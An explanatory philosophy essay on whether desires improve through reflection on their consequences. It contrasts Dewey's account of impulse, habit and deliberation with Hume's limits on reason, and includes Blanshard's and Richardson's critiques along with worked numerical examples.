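# Whether desires can be improved by reflecting on their consequences

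## What does it mean for a desire to become better?

People revise their desires throughout their lives, often because of what happened when an earlier desire came true. Philosophers disagree about how to describe these revisions. The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) thought of them as a kind of learning. He held that a person can test a desire by acting on it, roughly as a scientist tests a hypothesis, and so find out what is worth wanting. On an older view, which goes back to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, people can learn what a thing is like and how to get it, but learning does not extend to what they ultimately want.

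*Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an everyday case that both sides can use. A woman who likes ice cream eats it without much thought, and afterwards her stomach hurts. She eventually works out that the ice cream is the cause, because she cannot digest lactose. Many people in her place would wish they had never wanted it. She considers giving it up or taking pills that prevent the symptoms, but settles on a lactose-free brand because the pills are a bother and the substitute tastes just as good. From then on she wants something different. Most people would say she also wants something better, but it is hard to say what "better" adds to "different" here.

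### Desires, preferences and ends

A desire is a state that moves a person towards some outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that this state is a disposition, so that to desire tea is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring tea. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie have each defended a rival theory, on which a desire is more like a perception, and to desire tea is for tea to appear good. Appearances can mislead, as when a straight stick looks bent in water, so on the rival theory it makes sense to speak of correcting a desire, whereas a bare disposition to get tea contains nothing that could be mistaken. The rival theory has trouble with animals, because rats plainly want to get away from cats, but it is doubtful that they represent anything as good. Dewey used the word "desire" more narrowly, for wants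 that a person has formed with an outcome in mind, so his "desires" are close to what most people would call purposes or plans.

A preference, unlike a desire, ranks one option above another, and people reveal preferences both by choosing and by saying what they would choose. In the ice cream case, the woman may still feel drawn to ordinary ice cream, and so still desire it, even though she prefers the substitute every time. An observer could not tell from her purchases alone whether she still had that desire.

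People want some things as means to something else, and other things for their own sake, which are called final ends. A person can want the same thing in both ways at once. For example, a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise.

Naturalism about value is the view that value judgements concern facts that ordinary experience and science can investigate. Dewey held this view. He thought the grounds for a value judgement lie in human conduct and its results, so nobody needs to appeal to God's commands, Platonic Forms or pure reason. If the judgement is "The lactose-free brand is better for her", she can find evidence for or against it by eating some. But naturalism does not settle how much there is to find out, since a naturalist could hold that the only facts in this area are facts about who likes what.

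### Hume's limit

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume counts desire among the direct passions, which arise immediately from good or evil, from pain or pleasure (*Of liberty and necessity*). He also argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act (*Of the influencing motives of the will*).

He starts from the claim that when people expect pain or pleasure from something, they feel an aversion or an attraction to it, and the feeling then spreads to whatever they take to be its causes and effects. People discover these causal connections by reasoning. As they discover new ones, their behaviour changes, but the motivation still comes from the expected pain or pleasure. If a person cared about neither the cause nor the effect, learning that one produces the other would not motivate her. The woman with the stomach ache fits this description. She disliked stomach aches all along, and the discovery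 about lactose extended that dislike to their cause.

Hume's other argument concerns what a passion is. A belief represents the world and can therefore misrepresent it. A passion, he thinks, represents nothing. An angry person's anger refers to other objects no more than her thirst does, or her being over five feet tall, and a state that represents nothing cannot contradict the truth. It follows that a passion can count as unreasonable only through some belief that comes with it, and Hume allows two ways for this to happen:

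- The passion rests on a belief in something that does not exist.
- The person, in acting on the passion, picks means that will not achieve the end.

In Hume's example, someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops longing for it once he is convinced that it is not. Hume adds that even here the error strictly belongs to the judgement, not to the passion.

If a desire involves no false belief of either kind, Hume argues, reason can neither justify nor condemn it. He writes that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ...". More relevant here, he adds that it is no more contrary to reason to prefer what one admits is one's own lesser good to one's greater good. So a person could foresee every consequence of what she wants, agree that another course would be better for her, and go on wanting exactly as before without making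 a mistake of reason.

There is a tidy mathematical version of this picture in a model that Richard Jeffrey published in 1977, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets it out. The utility of an option is the average value of all the possible worlds in which the person takes it, weighted by their probability. When she learns that some proposition A is true, she drops the worlds in which A is false, and the new utility of an option X is the old utility of A and X together:

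*U*<sub>A</sub>(X) = *U*(A ∩ X)

As an invented example, suppose the woman values a world in which she eats ice cream and feels fine at 10, one in which she eats it and gets a stomach ache at −20, and one in which she eats none at 0. While she thinks the chance of a stomach ache is one in ten, eating has a utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, so she eats. Once she learns that ice cream always makes her ill, eating has a utility of −20, so she stops. Her preference has reversed, but the three values are the same. In Jeffrey's model they can never change, because learning changes probabilities but not the value of complete outcomes.

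How much of ordinary life fits the model is a separate question. In an influential paper of the same year, the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that stable preferences could explain even addiction, fashion and the effects of advertising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences expresses scepticism, because such models work only under fairly strong restrictions. People also seem to grow tired of a favourite mustard without learning anything new about it.

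### Why final ends seem to escape criticism

In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his later *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume gives reason a considerable share in praise and blame, because only reason can show what a quality or an action tends to produce. Peter Millican, in *Hume's Ethics* (2023), uses the *Enquiry* to argue against the common reading that Hume makes reason wholly impotent and ends up a moral sceptic. This correction seems fair, but Hume also holds in the *Enquiry* that reason can never account for the ultimate ends of action, which appeal to human feeling alone.

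The argument for that claim is a chain of questions. A man who is asked why he exercises will say that he wants to stay healthy. If asked why he wants health, he will say that illness is painful. If asked why he minds pain, he has no further answer. His desires to exercise and to be healthy each rest on a belief about cause and effect (exercise protects health, illness hurts), and evidence could overturn either belief. His dislike of pain rests on no such belief, so evidence can't undermine it in the same way.

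Some philosophers hold that desires are beliefs that something is good, so people can criticise them as they criticise any belief. Defenders of Hume reply that a belief should fit the world and is mistaken if it does not, whereas the world is supposed to fit a desire, so a desire is not mistaken just because it is unfulfilled. David Lewis also argued that, within a standard form of decision theory, equating a rational person's desires with her beliefs about goodness leads to inconsistencies. Several philosophers have responded by formulating the equation differently, and the question remains open.

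Another way around the problem appeals to desires about desires. A smoker may want not to want cigarettes, which seems to give her a standpoint from which to criticise the craving. Yet she probably wants this because she wants to stay well, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire suggests that most desires about desires are means to other ends in this way. If so, the same questions arise about her desire for health. If she instead wants to be free of the craving for its own sake, she has one more final end, and we still need a reason why it should overrule her desire to smoke. Hume could explain why she would describe herself as siding with reason. He observed that some desires are calm and cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for reason, and that what people call strength of mind is the victory of calm passions over violent ones.

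All of this assumes that a person has her final ends before she considers what she would have to give up to pursue them and what would result. Dewey rejected that assumption, which accounts for most of his disagreement with Hume's followers.

### Three questions about a changed desire

Arguments about whether reflection improves desires tend to run three questions together:

1. Do desires change when people learn what those desires lead to? This is a question for psychology, and observation and experiment can answer it.
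2. Is the changed desire an improvement? This is a question of evaluation, and nobody can answer it without some standard of better and worse.
3. Does the improvement reveal something that was already true about what is worth wanting? This belongs to metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what value judgements are about and whether they can be true.

A person can say yes to the psychological question and no to the metaethical one. Suppose a man who has always wanted a house in the country buys one, finds that the journey to work takes three hours a day, and within a year no longer wants to live there. Learning the consequences has changed his desire, but he may deny that he discovered the house was never worth having. He says he used to care more about a garden than about free evenings, and now he cares more about the evenings. He learned a fact about train times, but he does not believe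 there was already a further fact about how many evenings a garden is worth. He can consistently call the change an improvement, because he sleeps better, or think of it as only a change.

### Four senses of "better"

The evaluative question needs a standard, and people who call one desire better than another may have any of four in mind.

They may mean that the desire is better informed, in that it rests on true and reasonably full beliefs about its object and consequences. A desire can improve this way without changing its object. A novice and a connoisseur may like the same thing, but the connoisseur can say which of its features she likes and has enough experience to be fairly sure that no further discovery would put her off. Hume's limit leaves ample room for this kind of improvement, and some theories define a person's good in terms of what she would want if fully informed. But information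 can also change a desire without improving it. A man who learns that his favourite cheese is ripened by bacteria much like those on human feet may never want it again. His disgust rests on a true belief, but it is hard to see what he has gained.

Or they may mean that the desire fits better with the person's other desires. The standard example is a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A. She owns A and will pay ten cents for any swap she prefers. A dealer trades her C for A, then B for C, then A for B, which leaves her with the stamp she started with and thirty cents less. The example assumes, among other things, that she would always pay some sum for a swap, however much she had already paid. Even so, most people would agree that something is wrong with her preferences. But she could make them coherent by reversing any one of the three, so coherence alone doesn't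 determine which she should change. A person with perfectly coherent desires may also want terrible things.

A third standard is how satisfied the person is when the desire is fulfilled. A desire is fulfilled once the wanted state of affairs occurs, whatever the person feels, and many people have felt flat after getting exactly what they wanted. Wanting things one will be glad to have therefore seems an improvement. But people who have had very little can learn to be satisfied with that. For this reason, critics object to happiness as a measure of welfare, since oppressive arrangements can score well on it if the people living under them are content.

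Finally, a better desire may be one that aims at something desirable, meaning worth having and not merely desired. Someone who delights in other people's misfortunes could know all the relevant facts, have no conflicting desires, and be very satisfied whenever a neighbour falls ill. Most people would still call his desire for those misfortunes bad. Hume could share their disapproval, but he could not say that the man had made a mistake in reasoning.

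Dewey thought that experience could improve desires in this last sense too. The ice cream seems good to the woman as she eats it, but she judges that it is not really good when she considers its consequences and how she values them. On this account, the apparent good and the real good differ by how much of the consequences she considers. A follower of Hume will point out that her judgement still depends on her own dislike of pain, and will suspect that Dewey has only combined the other three senses with some care. *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) gives Dewey's psychology, which starts from impulse and habit, and his short monograph *Theory of Valuation* (1939) argues that people can test judgements of value by their results. The 1932 edition of the *Ethics*, a textbook he wrote with James Tufts, applies the same ideas to moral theory.

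## How do desires grow out of impulse and habit?

A newborn baby sucks, cries, stretches, grasps whatever is within reach and looks at faces. In *Human Nature and Conduct*, Dewey traces all later conduct back to activities like these, which he calls impulses. An impulse is an unlearned tendency to act, and it has no aim. Sucking gets the baby milk, but she doesn't know beforehand that it will, so she cannot be sucking to get it.

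Elizabeth Anderson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Dewey's ethics explains that he saw children as always on the move, whether or not they need anything. He thought they obviously do not fit the many accounts of motivation that start from desire, in which a person lacks something, wants it, acts to get it, and then rests until the next lack. The entry adds that impulses are more plastic than desires. A desire for milk is already directed at milk, whereas an impulse can develop in many directions. In Dewey's example, fear may grow into cowardice or prudent caution, and a man may end up mainly afraid of his ancestors' spirits, his friends' disapproval, fresh air or Bolshevism.

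### How a baby comes to want something

A hungry baby at first cries without any purpose. Someone feeds her, and the hunger goes away. She notices that milk follows crying, and eventually she cries because she expects milk. The cry may sound the same as before, but Dewey considers this her first desire because she now has an outcome in mind and is using a means to reach it.

A baby's later desires depend a good deal on how other people react to her crying. According to Anderson's entry, parents who respond to every cry spoil her, and her desires multiply without regard for anyone else. Parents who respond selectively teach her when crying works and also affect what she cries for, because she has to adjust her desires to other people's claims.

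Dewey says that a baby's anger is a physical spasm with no particular meaning, and that it becomes sulking, revenge or indignation through the way the people around her respond to it. Those people, without whom she would die within hours, already have settled habits. He concludes that habit matters more than impulse in explaining conduct, even though impulse comes first in a person's life.

He supports this by comparing societies. He argues that human beings everywhere have roughly the same impulses, yet these have gone into both human sacrifice in Peru and the tenderness of St Francis, and into both absolute monarchy and parliamentary government. Impulses that hardly vary cannot explain such large differences, so the explanation must lie in what people have learned. This is a good argument against tracing each custom to its own instinct, but it does not show that people could learn to want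 anything. Shared impulses might still rule out some desires or make them very hard to teach.

### Why willpower is not enough

A habit, in Dewey's sense, is a learned way of acting, and people pick up the most important ones from their society. Anderson uses food as an example. A child just starting on solids may eat nearly anything, but she soon learns what her society counts as food, what belongs at a birthday party and what is fit only for animals. Perhaps people once ate some animal, suffered a disaster soon after, and concluded that the gods were angry. The child can feel real disgust at that animal long after everyone has forgotten the disaster.

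Habits are useful largely because they mostly work without the person's awareness. Someone who had to think about each step could hardly walk and talk at the same time. Dewey also insists that a habit is active even when nobody can see it. For example, a man who can walk judges distances as a walker even while sitting still, and a sailor notices things at sea that a passenger would miss. Character, on this view, is the way a person's habits affect one another, so changing one habit may alter how the others work.

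This is why Dewey thought so little of willpower. In an example he takes from a friend, a man with bad posture is told to stand up straight, and everyone assumes that he only has to want to. He braces himself and stands differently for a while, but only "a different kind of badly". He takes the new position to be the right one because it feels unusual. He has never stood properly, so he doesn't know what it is like, and his idea of standing straight comes from the same habits as his slouch.

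A heavy drinker who keeps thinking about not drinking is in a similar position, since the thought of drink is what sets the habit off. Dewey's advice to both men is to stop thinking about the goal and find something else to do. The drinker needs some other interest that gets in the way of drinking and leads on to a different routine. The man with the slouch needs a movement that he does not associate with standing at all. Dewey probably overstates his case here, because some smokers do stop on the day they decide to. He could reply that their decision succeeded by way of other habits they already had, but it would be hard to find a case that refuted this reply. (Later psychologists have studied habits in the laboratory, and their results bear on the question of whether people come to want what they have found good.)

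Dewey draws a more worrying conclusion from the posture example: "Only the man whose habits are already good can know what the good is." If habit were the only influence, reflection could do little for someone with bad habits, because he would use those same habits to judge them. But Dewey argues that no set of habits uses up all of a person's impulses, and that the unused ones can disrupt an old routine and provide a starting point for a new one. In adults this tends to happen suddenly, in a crisis or a religious conversion.

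Dewey preferred that habits change gradually, so he looked to education, because children's impulses have not yet hardened into routine. He complains that most adults have given children training, by which he means fitting them to existing customs as early as possible, and have judged a child good if she causes little trouble. He wanted schools to form different habits, such as independent judgement and a readiness to experiment. Like other habits, these would operate without constant effort, but they would also make a person's other habits easier to revise. However, teachers have the habits of their own generation. Dewey knew this, and blamed adults' love of power and fear of novelty for how little had changed.

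### What happens when a habit fails

People do not normally examine a habit while it works. Dewey writes that "only a hitch in its workings occasions emotion and provokes thought." The hitch may be an obstacle, a change in circumstances that makes an old habit fail, or a clash with people who have different customs.

Dewey compares a person to a traveller who is walking confidently, paying no attention to the path, when something stops him. For a moment he is only confused. Then he feels an impulse to look around, and his old habits give him a sense of where he was heading and how much ground he has covered, and let him recognise the things in front of him. He begins to remember, observe and plan. Dewey thinks conscious thought needs both impulse and habit, since with habit alone the traveller would have repeated the same movements, and with impulse alone he would have thrashed about.

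The planning stage is deliberation, which Dewey describes as "a dramatic rehearsal (in imagination)" of competing courses of action. Suppose a nurse in a small town is offered better-paid work in the capital. She imagines the new ward, the rent, the journey home at Christmas, and what her mother will say. Then she imagines turning the job down and going to work on Monday as usual. A habit or an impulse prompts each course, and she can try each in imagination, where, unlike in real life, she can take back anything she does.

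The nurse deliberates by reacting now to the scenes she imagines. Some cheer her up and some depress her, and if she pays attention she also learns something about herself. Dewey thought the utilitarians described deliberation as adding up future pleasures and pains. He objects that how much she will enjoy the capital depends on what she will be like by then and on her circumstances, and she can calculate neither. He also criticizes calculation on the grounds that things "sweet in anticipation are bitter in actual taste", but he does not quite face the fact that this applies equally to the nurse's cheerfulness at the thought of the capital. Her rehearsal can suggest what to try, but she will have to live there to find out whether the move was right.

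Deliberation ends when a person imagines a course she can act on without further resistance. She began with too many conflicting preferences, and choice, for Dewey, is the point at which a single preference emerges from them. When choice goes badly, one object fills her imagination and she forgets everything else. People can bring this about on purpose, as Dewey says Oliver Cromwell did when he worked himself into a rage to do what his conscience would not justify. When choice goes well, the chosen course does some justice to each competing tendency, usually by modifying it. Dewey calls this working harmony reason, so he does not think of reason as a power that opposes desire. A person overcome by hatred needs more feelings, such as sympathy and curiosity, rather than fewer. Hume could agree with much of this, since he also denied that reason moves anyone by itself.

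Dewey uses the term "end-in-view" for the outcome that she foresees and adopts as her guide. In his archery example, people first shot and threw things by instinct, noticed where the missiles landed, liked some of the results, and began to take aim. They made targets only later, because aiming made shooting more interesting. So an end-in-view grows out of an activity that is already under way and serves to direct it. It need not be the activity's most important result. For example, a doctor's job feeds her family, but she seldom thinks about that while she is working.

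An end-in-view is also more definite than a wish. People had long watched birds and imagined flying, but on Dewey's account this remained a fancy until they studied how a bird stays up although it is heavier than air. A wish becomes an end-in-view only once the person has some idea of how to bring it about. (This connection between means and ends is the basis of his reply to Hume, which needs separate treatment.)

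### Prizing, appraising and desire

In *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education*, Dewey observes that "to value" can mean either to cherish something or to judge how much value it has compared with something else. He later called these prizing and appraising. To prize a thing is to care about it directly, with some tendency to pursue it or look after it, which even a baby can do. To appraise it is to ask whether one should care about it, given what it takes to get it and what it leads to.

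Anderson illustrates the difference between prizing something and judging its value with a child who sees an ice cream cone and shouts "goody!" The shout expresses her prizing, but it is not a judgement. If she says "I like ice cream", she is reporting a fact about herself, which is still not a value judgement. She makes a value judgement only when she considers whether to have the ice cream, perhaps because there is none left in the house and the shop is some way off.

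In Dewey's vocabulary, a desire combines prizing and appraising. The person still cares about the thing, but she has also considered it and settled on it as something to act for. His "desires" are therefore close to plans. Because a desire in this sense has already been appraised, reflection shapes desires by definition. A craving that survives all her reflection, but that she never plans to act on, would not count as a desire. The claim that could turn out false is that appraising a thing changes how much the person prizes it.

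Philosophers also disagree about what prizing is. By the time of *Theory of Valuation*, Dewey wanted to treat it as observable behaviour, leaving out private feelings, so that other people could check statements about what someone values. Brand Blanshard, a former pupil of Dewey's, attacks this in *Instrumentalism* with a thought experiment he takes from William James. A woman learns that her perfect suitor, who sends flowers at the right moments and responds to her every mood, has no consciousness and has never felt anything for her. She would surely run away, even though his behaviour would stay the same. McDonald gives a milder reading, on which valuing is mainly acting and caring for things, and emotion is only part of it. This reading fits Dewey's own psychology better, because the nurse's rehearsal relies on her being pleased or depressed by what she imagines, and nobody watching her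 could see most of that.

### The ice cream case, step by step

The woman who cannot digest lactose at first eats ice cream because she likes it. This is close to pure prizing, although an adult's likings are never quite as simple as a baby's, and she already knows roughly what to expect from a cone. She rolls the ice cream around on her tongue, notices the texture and bites the cone, and Dewey considers all this activity part of the enjoyment.

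Then her stomach hurts. At first she knows only that something is wrong. If she blames stress, she will look for a way to relax. She has to trace the pain to the ice cream before she can ask the useful question of what to eat instead. For Dewey, identifying the problem is already part of solving it.

She imagines her options in some detail, asking for instance whether the pills have side effects and what the lactose-free brand tastes like. She reacts to the consequences she pictures, so her appraisal draws on other things she prizes, such as comfort, convenience and taste. When she settles on the lactose-free brand, it becomes her end-in-view.

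She now has a desire in Dewey's sense. It has a new object, and she understands it better than she understood her old liking, because she can say what she wants and why. But she still has to eat the food, and if it tastes of chalk or her stomach hurts again, she will need to rethink. If it goes well and she tries a few more brands, she may come to like it as a connoisseur would, which Dewey calls taste.

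The example favours Dewey because the pain comes soon after the ice cream, and to the person who ate it. Many habits do their damage decades later, or to somebody else, and then the person may feel no pain to start the process.

### Does reflection always start with trouble?

Dewey sometimes writes as if valuation must begin with a problem, as when he says in *Theory of Valuation* that it "takes place only when there is something the matter." Eames (1961) quotes and criticises this passage in *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey's Theory of Valuation*.

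Blanshard replies with an example from his own reading. The historian James Anthony Froude weighed the evidence at length and concluded that Henry VIII was justified in divorcing Catherine of Aragon, but many thoughtful people have called the divorce monstrous. Blanshard wonders who is right. This is clearly a moral question, yet nothing has interrupted what he was doing, and none of his habits or desires conflict. The only conflict is between two bodies of evidence, and he does not have to do anything about a marriage that ended four centuries ago.

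A defender of Dewey might answer that the reader does meet an obstacle, because Froude's evidence upsets what he was used to believing. Blanshard anticipates this answer and says that if any puzzling fact counts as an obstacle, the claim that every problem involves one is hardly more than a tautology.

The defender would do better to give up the universal claim and keep a narrower one about desires. In his example, Blanshard judges Henry but does not come to want anything new, so the example leaves open how people revise what they want. He also allows that Dewey may be right about how thinking commonly starts. Dewey was not always strict on this point himself. As Eames shows, Dewey wrote elsewhere that enjoying a good thing "passes insensibly and inevitably into appraisal", and that experiences of it after the first contain at least a germ of criticism. In a footnote published in 1949, he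 went further, admitting that he had separated prizing from appraising too sharply and describing them as phases of a single development. On this view, someone can begin to examine a pleasure without any shock, by having it again and paying attention.

Eames complains that Dewey never explains where one phase gives way to the other, and this seems right. Still, the looser version better supports the claim that reflection improves desires. On the strict version, a landlord whose way of life suits him perfectly would have no occasion to reconsider it, however badly his tenants lived. Dewey can say that the tenants may resist, as parents resist a baby's crying, and that their resistance is the obstacle. He can add that a good education would have made the landlord curious about his tenants before they complained. But if the tenants are too weak to resist and the landlord never had such an education,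 nothing in Dewey's psychology makes him likely to start reflecting.

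## Can thinking about means and consequences change our ends?

A follower of Hume can accept everything Dewey says about impulse, habit and deliberation, and still insist that foresight only helps people get what they want, not decide what to want. On this view, the woman who gave up ordinary ice cream found a better way to get two things she already wanted, a pleasant taste and a comfortable stomach. Philosophers call this position instrumentalism about practical reason. It is different from Dewey's own theory of thinking, which he also called "instrumentalism". Buckareff, in *Elijah Millgram, Practical Induction*, describes instrumentalists as holding that practical reasoning starts from desires it cannot revise and finds ways to satisfy them.

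According to Elizabeth Anderson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, this leads to the standard objection to Dewey. If people judge everything by its consequences, each judgement will depend on another for ever unless something stops the chain. Dewey could stop it with a highest good that people know by some means other than practical reasoning, but he didn't believe in one. He could instead stop it with whatever each person happens to like, but then his theory seems to be the same as Hume's with more psychology added.

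### The walker and the ditch

Dewey replies that people do not have a complete end in mind before they think about means. In one example, a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. She thinks of jumping and checks how wide it is, then thinks of making a bridge and looks for a log. Once she has found one and worked out where it would reach across, she knows much more exactly what going to the lake would involve.

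In Anderson's example, a walker wants to reach a lake, but the only suitable log to cross is narrow at one end. She has poor balance, a fall would injure her seriously, and a hungry-looking bear is on the far side. She decides that the lake isn't so attractive. If she had treated reaching the lake as a fixed end and asked only how to get there, she would have crossed the log and faced the bear. Dewey concludes that people who inquire into means are also appraising the end. He adds that every end has consequences of its own, so nothing a person aims at is only an end.

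This reply could support either of two claims, and Dewey does not always keep them apart:

- **The weak claim:** the costs and consequences of an end affect whether it is worth pursuing.
- **The strong claim:** an end has no value apart from its means and consequences.

The ditch example supports only the weak claim, which Hume could accept without changing his view. The walker turns back because she would rather not be injured or eaten, and nothing suggests that she values lakes any less. If someone built a footbridge and removed the bear, she would presumably go on.

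### Burning houses to roast pigs

Dewey defends the strong claim with a story from Lamb's comic essay *A Dissertation upon Roast Pig* (1822) about how people in ancient China discovered roast pork. A cottage accidentally burns down with a litter of pigs inside, and a boy finds that the pigs taste wonderful. In Dewey's retelling, people then build more houses, put pigs in them and burn them down. He argues that if ends had their value independently of means, there would be "nothing absurd, nothing ridiculous, in this procedure".

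But the absurdity is easy to explain without the strong claim. Suppose a villager values a pork dinner at 10 and a house at 500. If he burns the house to get the dinner, he is 490 worse off, and he could have settled on each value separately before comparing them. The end of the story does not support Dewey either. In Lamb's essay, people eventually find less destructive ways to cook pork, but they want it as much as ever, so they have changed only their means, which is how Hume thought learning affects conduct.

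### The man buying a suit

Dewey's better example is a man buying a suit, who has to consider its price, durability and style. Dewey thinks the man can't tell how much style matters until he sees it combined with the other qualities of the suits on offer and considers what he will use the suit for. An instrumentalist will say that the man walks into the shop with settled priorities and adds up how well each suit meets them. Dewey answers that the man would then hardly need to deliberate, because he could look at the suits and choose on impulse.

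In Anderson's fuller version of the story, the man usually cares about cheapness and durability, but he needs this suit for interviews for a job that would pay far more than he earns now. He may decide to give style more weight because he has to make a good impression, or because he expects to care more about style once he can afford it. Or he may decide that he will wear the suit only until he gets the job, so durability hardly matters.

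In an invented example, each suit has a mark out of ten for durability, cheapness and style, and the man multiplies each mark by the weight he gives that quality. His usual weights are 3 for durability, 3 for cheapness and 1 for style. With the interviews in mind, he changes them to 1, 2 and 4.

| | Durability | Cheapness | Style | Total, usual weights | Total, interview weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
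| Plain suit | 8 | 8 | 2 | 50 | 32 |
| Stylish suit | 5 | 2 | 9 | 30 | 45 |

The instrumentalist can explain why the man's choice reverses without supposing that his values have changed, by keeping the usual weights and counting the job as a further consequence. Suppose the job is worth 100 to him, and he has a 20% chance of getting it in the plain suit and a 50% chance in the stylish one. The plain suit now scores 50 + 20 = 70 and the stylish one 30 + 50 = 80. On this account, he buys the stylish suit for the salary and cares about style for its own sake as little as before.

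The instrumentalist faces a harder case when the value of one quality depends on another. Durability matters more to the man in a suit he enjoys wearing than in one he doesn't. He might value a plain, flimsy suit at 0, a plain, durable one at 1, a stylish, flimsy one at 4 and a stylish, durable one at 10. Durability then adds 1 to a plain suit and 6 to a stylish one, so adding up a fixed value for each quality doesn't work. But the instrumentalist can still say that the man has fixed values for whole suits. Jeffrey's model already assigns values to complete outcomes in this way.

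Dewey's argument can go further only if the man had no ranking of whole suits until he formed one in the shop. This is plausible, because few people have opinions about combinations they have never come across. But an observer would find it hard to tell whether the man had formed a ranking or discovered one he already had.

Dewey also thought that deliberation can alter what people prize directly. This goes further than the weak claim but doesn't require the strong one. As Anderson explains, the man may come out of the shop caring more about style than when he went in. She compares this to the way people come to admire a finely balanced tool that they first wanted only for what it could do. If the man still likes stylish suits after he has retired and has nobody to impress, he has acquired a new final end by thinking about means.

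### Blanshard's mountain

In *Instrumentalism*, Brand Blanshard attacks the strong claim. He illustrates Dewey's view with a student who has a free concert ticket and wants to go. The student learns that the hall is about two hours away, that a taxi would be expensive, and that he would get home well past midnight and be half asleep the next day. His desire to go disappears. Blanshard agrees that sensible people consider such things, but he thinks they do it by weighing the value of the music against the trouble of getting there, which would be impossible if the music had no value apart from the journey.

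His main example is Burke Mountain in Vermont, near the house where he spent many summers. From the tower at the top he could see the White Mountains to the east and the Green Mountains to the west. The climb was tiring, and he would not have made it when he was ill or feeling lazy. There was also a road to the summit, so he imagines climbing the mountain on a Wednesday and going up again on Thursday in a friend's comfortable Lincoln. If the strong claim were true, he argues, the view should have a different value on each day. He finds it obvious that the value is the same, and he thinks this is why he can so easily compare it with the different amounts of effort the two trips take.

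Blanshard then argues that the strong claim is circular. If the value of the end depends on the value of the means, and vice versa, a person must know each before she can work out the other, so she can never work out either.

Blanshard also suspects that Dewey drew the claim from a theory of judgement rather than from experience. Dewey held that every judgement is a tool for guiding action. Someone who judges that a view would be worth having in itself, whatever came before or after, is not deciding what to do, so Dewey had to treat her question as empty. Blanshard doubts that anyone could hold this position consistently. He cites a Professor Mitchell, who pointed out that Dewey valued academic freedom and industrial democracy highly without being able to show how to bring them about.

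Attitudes are also a problem for the strong claim. Many people think it is bad to enjoy another person's suffering even if nothing comes of it. Dewey replies that a character trait is a tendency to act, and that people condemn this one mainly because it leads to cruelty. Anderson adds that someone who laughs at the victims of an earthquake strengthens the trait in himself, even if he harms nobody. A sympathetic person will hate the laughter without first checking its effects, but Dewey can say that reflection on what such attitudes usually lead to justifies her reaction. This seems right, but if a dying man laughs at the news alone in his room, his character has no time to get worse, and most people would still think there was something bad about his enjoyment itself.

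### What Dewey can keep

Dewey has a good answer to the charge of circularity, because two quantities can depend on each other and both be fixed. Let *v* be the value of the view to a particular walker and *c* the value of the climb, and suppose that:

*v* = 8 + 0.5*c*

*c* = −7 + 0.5*v*

The view would be worth 8 to her if she didn't mind the climb, but an unpleasant climb spoils it somewhat. The climb would be worth −7 if there were nothing to see at the top, but a good view makes it easier to bear. The only values that fit both equations are *v* = 6 for the view and *c* = −4 for the climb. The whole trip is worth 2, so she goes.

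But the answer depends on the numbers 8 and −7, which are what the view and the climb would each be worth to her if the other counted for nothing. If we remove them, the equations become *v* = 0.5*c* and *c* = 0.5*v*, whose only solution is that both are worth zero. So Blanshard's argument fails against the claim that means and ends affect each other's value, but succeeds against the claim that neither has any value of its own.

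On these figures the view is worth 6 to the walker if she climbs and 8 if the drive costs her nothing, so her experience differs from Blanshard's. Other people say that a view is better when they have earned it. Blanshard's example refutes the strong claim by showing that the value of an end can stay the same when the means change, but it doesn't show that it always does.

A defender of Dewey could reply that Blanshard has misunderstood what Dewey means by an end. In *Means and Ends* (1938, reprinted in a magazine in 1964), Dewey distinguishes the end-in-view from the actual outcome. A man who is going to build a house forms an idea of it by considering which means are likely to work. That idea is his end-in-view and directs his building, while the house itself is the outcome. Similarly, climbing Burke Mountain for the view and driving up for the view are different plans, and they can differ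 in value even if the view is the same. Dewey also used "value" narrowly. In one of his examples, a man who hears that he has inherited a fortune is delighted at once, but he values something in Dewey's sense only when he begins to want something done with the money.

This makes the strong claim easier to defend, but only by making it largely a matter of how Dewey uses the words "end" and "value". Blanshard never denied that the worth of a whole trip depends on all its parts. Dewey would do better to give up the strong claim and keep the more modest one that the suit example suggests: when people consider means and consequences, they sometimes come to care more or less about a thing for its own sake.

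Blanshard accepts that people's values change as they see things in new relations, but thinks means and consequences are the wrong relations to stress. A man who returns in middle age to the garden where he played as a child finds it smaller and less mysterious, because he now knows a much larger world. He may not have thought about the garden in the meantime. Blanshard thinks people outgrow comic strips in a similar way, without working out what comic strips lead to. This is a fair correction to Dewey, and it also counts against Hume's followers, since the man has not just discovered a new means to something he wanted as a boy.

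### Richardson on making vague ends more specific

Henry Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, argues that thinking can change people's ends rationally, and not just in the way a bad smell can change what a person wants for dinner. He argues that the ends people start with are not "absolute", meaning that they need not apply to every possible act. A person can therefore reason about an end by replacing it with a more specific version, a process he calls specification.

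For example, suppose a woman wants to be a good friend and to be honest. An old friend asks her to recommend him for a job that she knows he cannot do. If being a good friend means doing whatever friends ask, she has to lie. After some thought, she decides that it means helping friends without deceiving other people, and she offers to help him look for different work. She still wants to be a good friend, but she has clarified what that involves rather than found a means to it. She has a reason to prefer this more exact idea of friendship because it fits with her honesty.

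Coherence alone may not be enough to guide such a change. The woman could also have made her ends fit together by deciding that honesty allows lies on behalf of friends. *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001), a doctoral dissertation, argues that coherence as philosophers normally understand it is not enough for rationality. Practical reasoning takes place over time, and even a small change in circumstances may radically change which set of goals is the most coherent. If the woman always adopted the most coherent set, she might have one idea of friendship in March and another in April. She needs some reason to keep an idea once she has adopted it.

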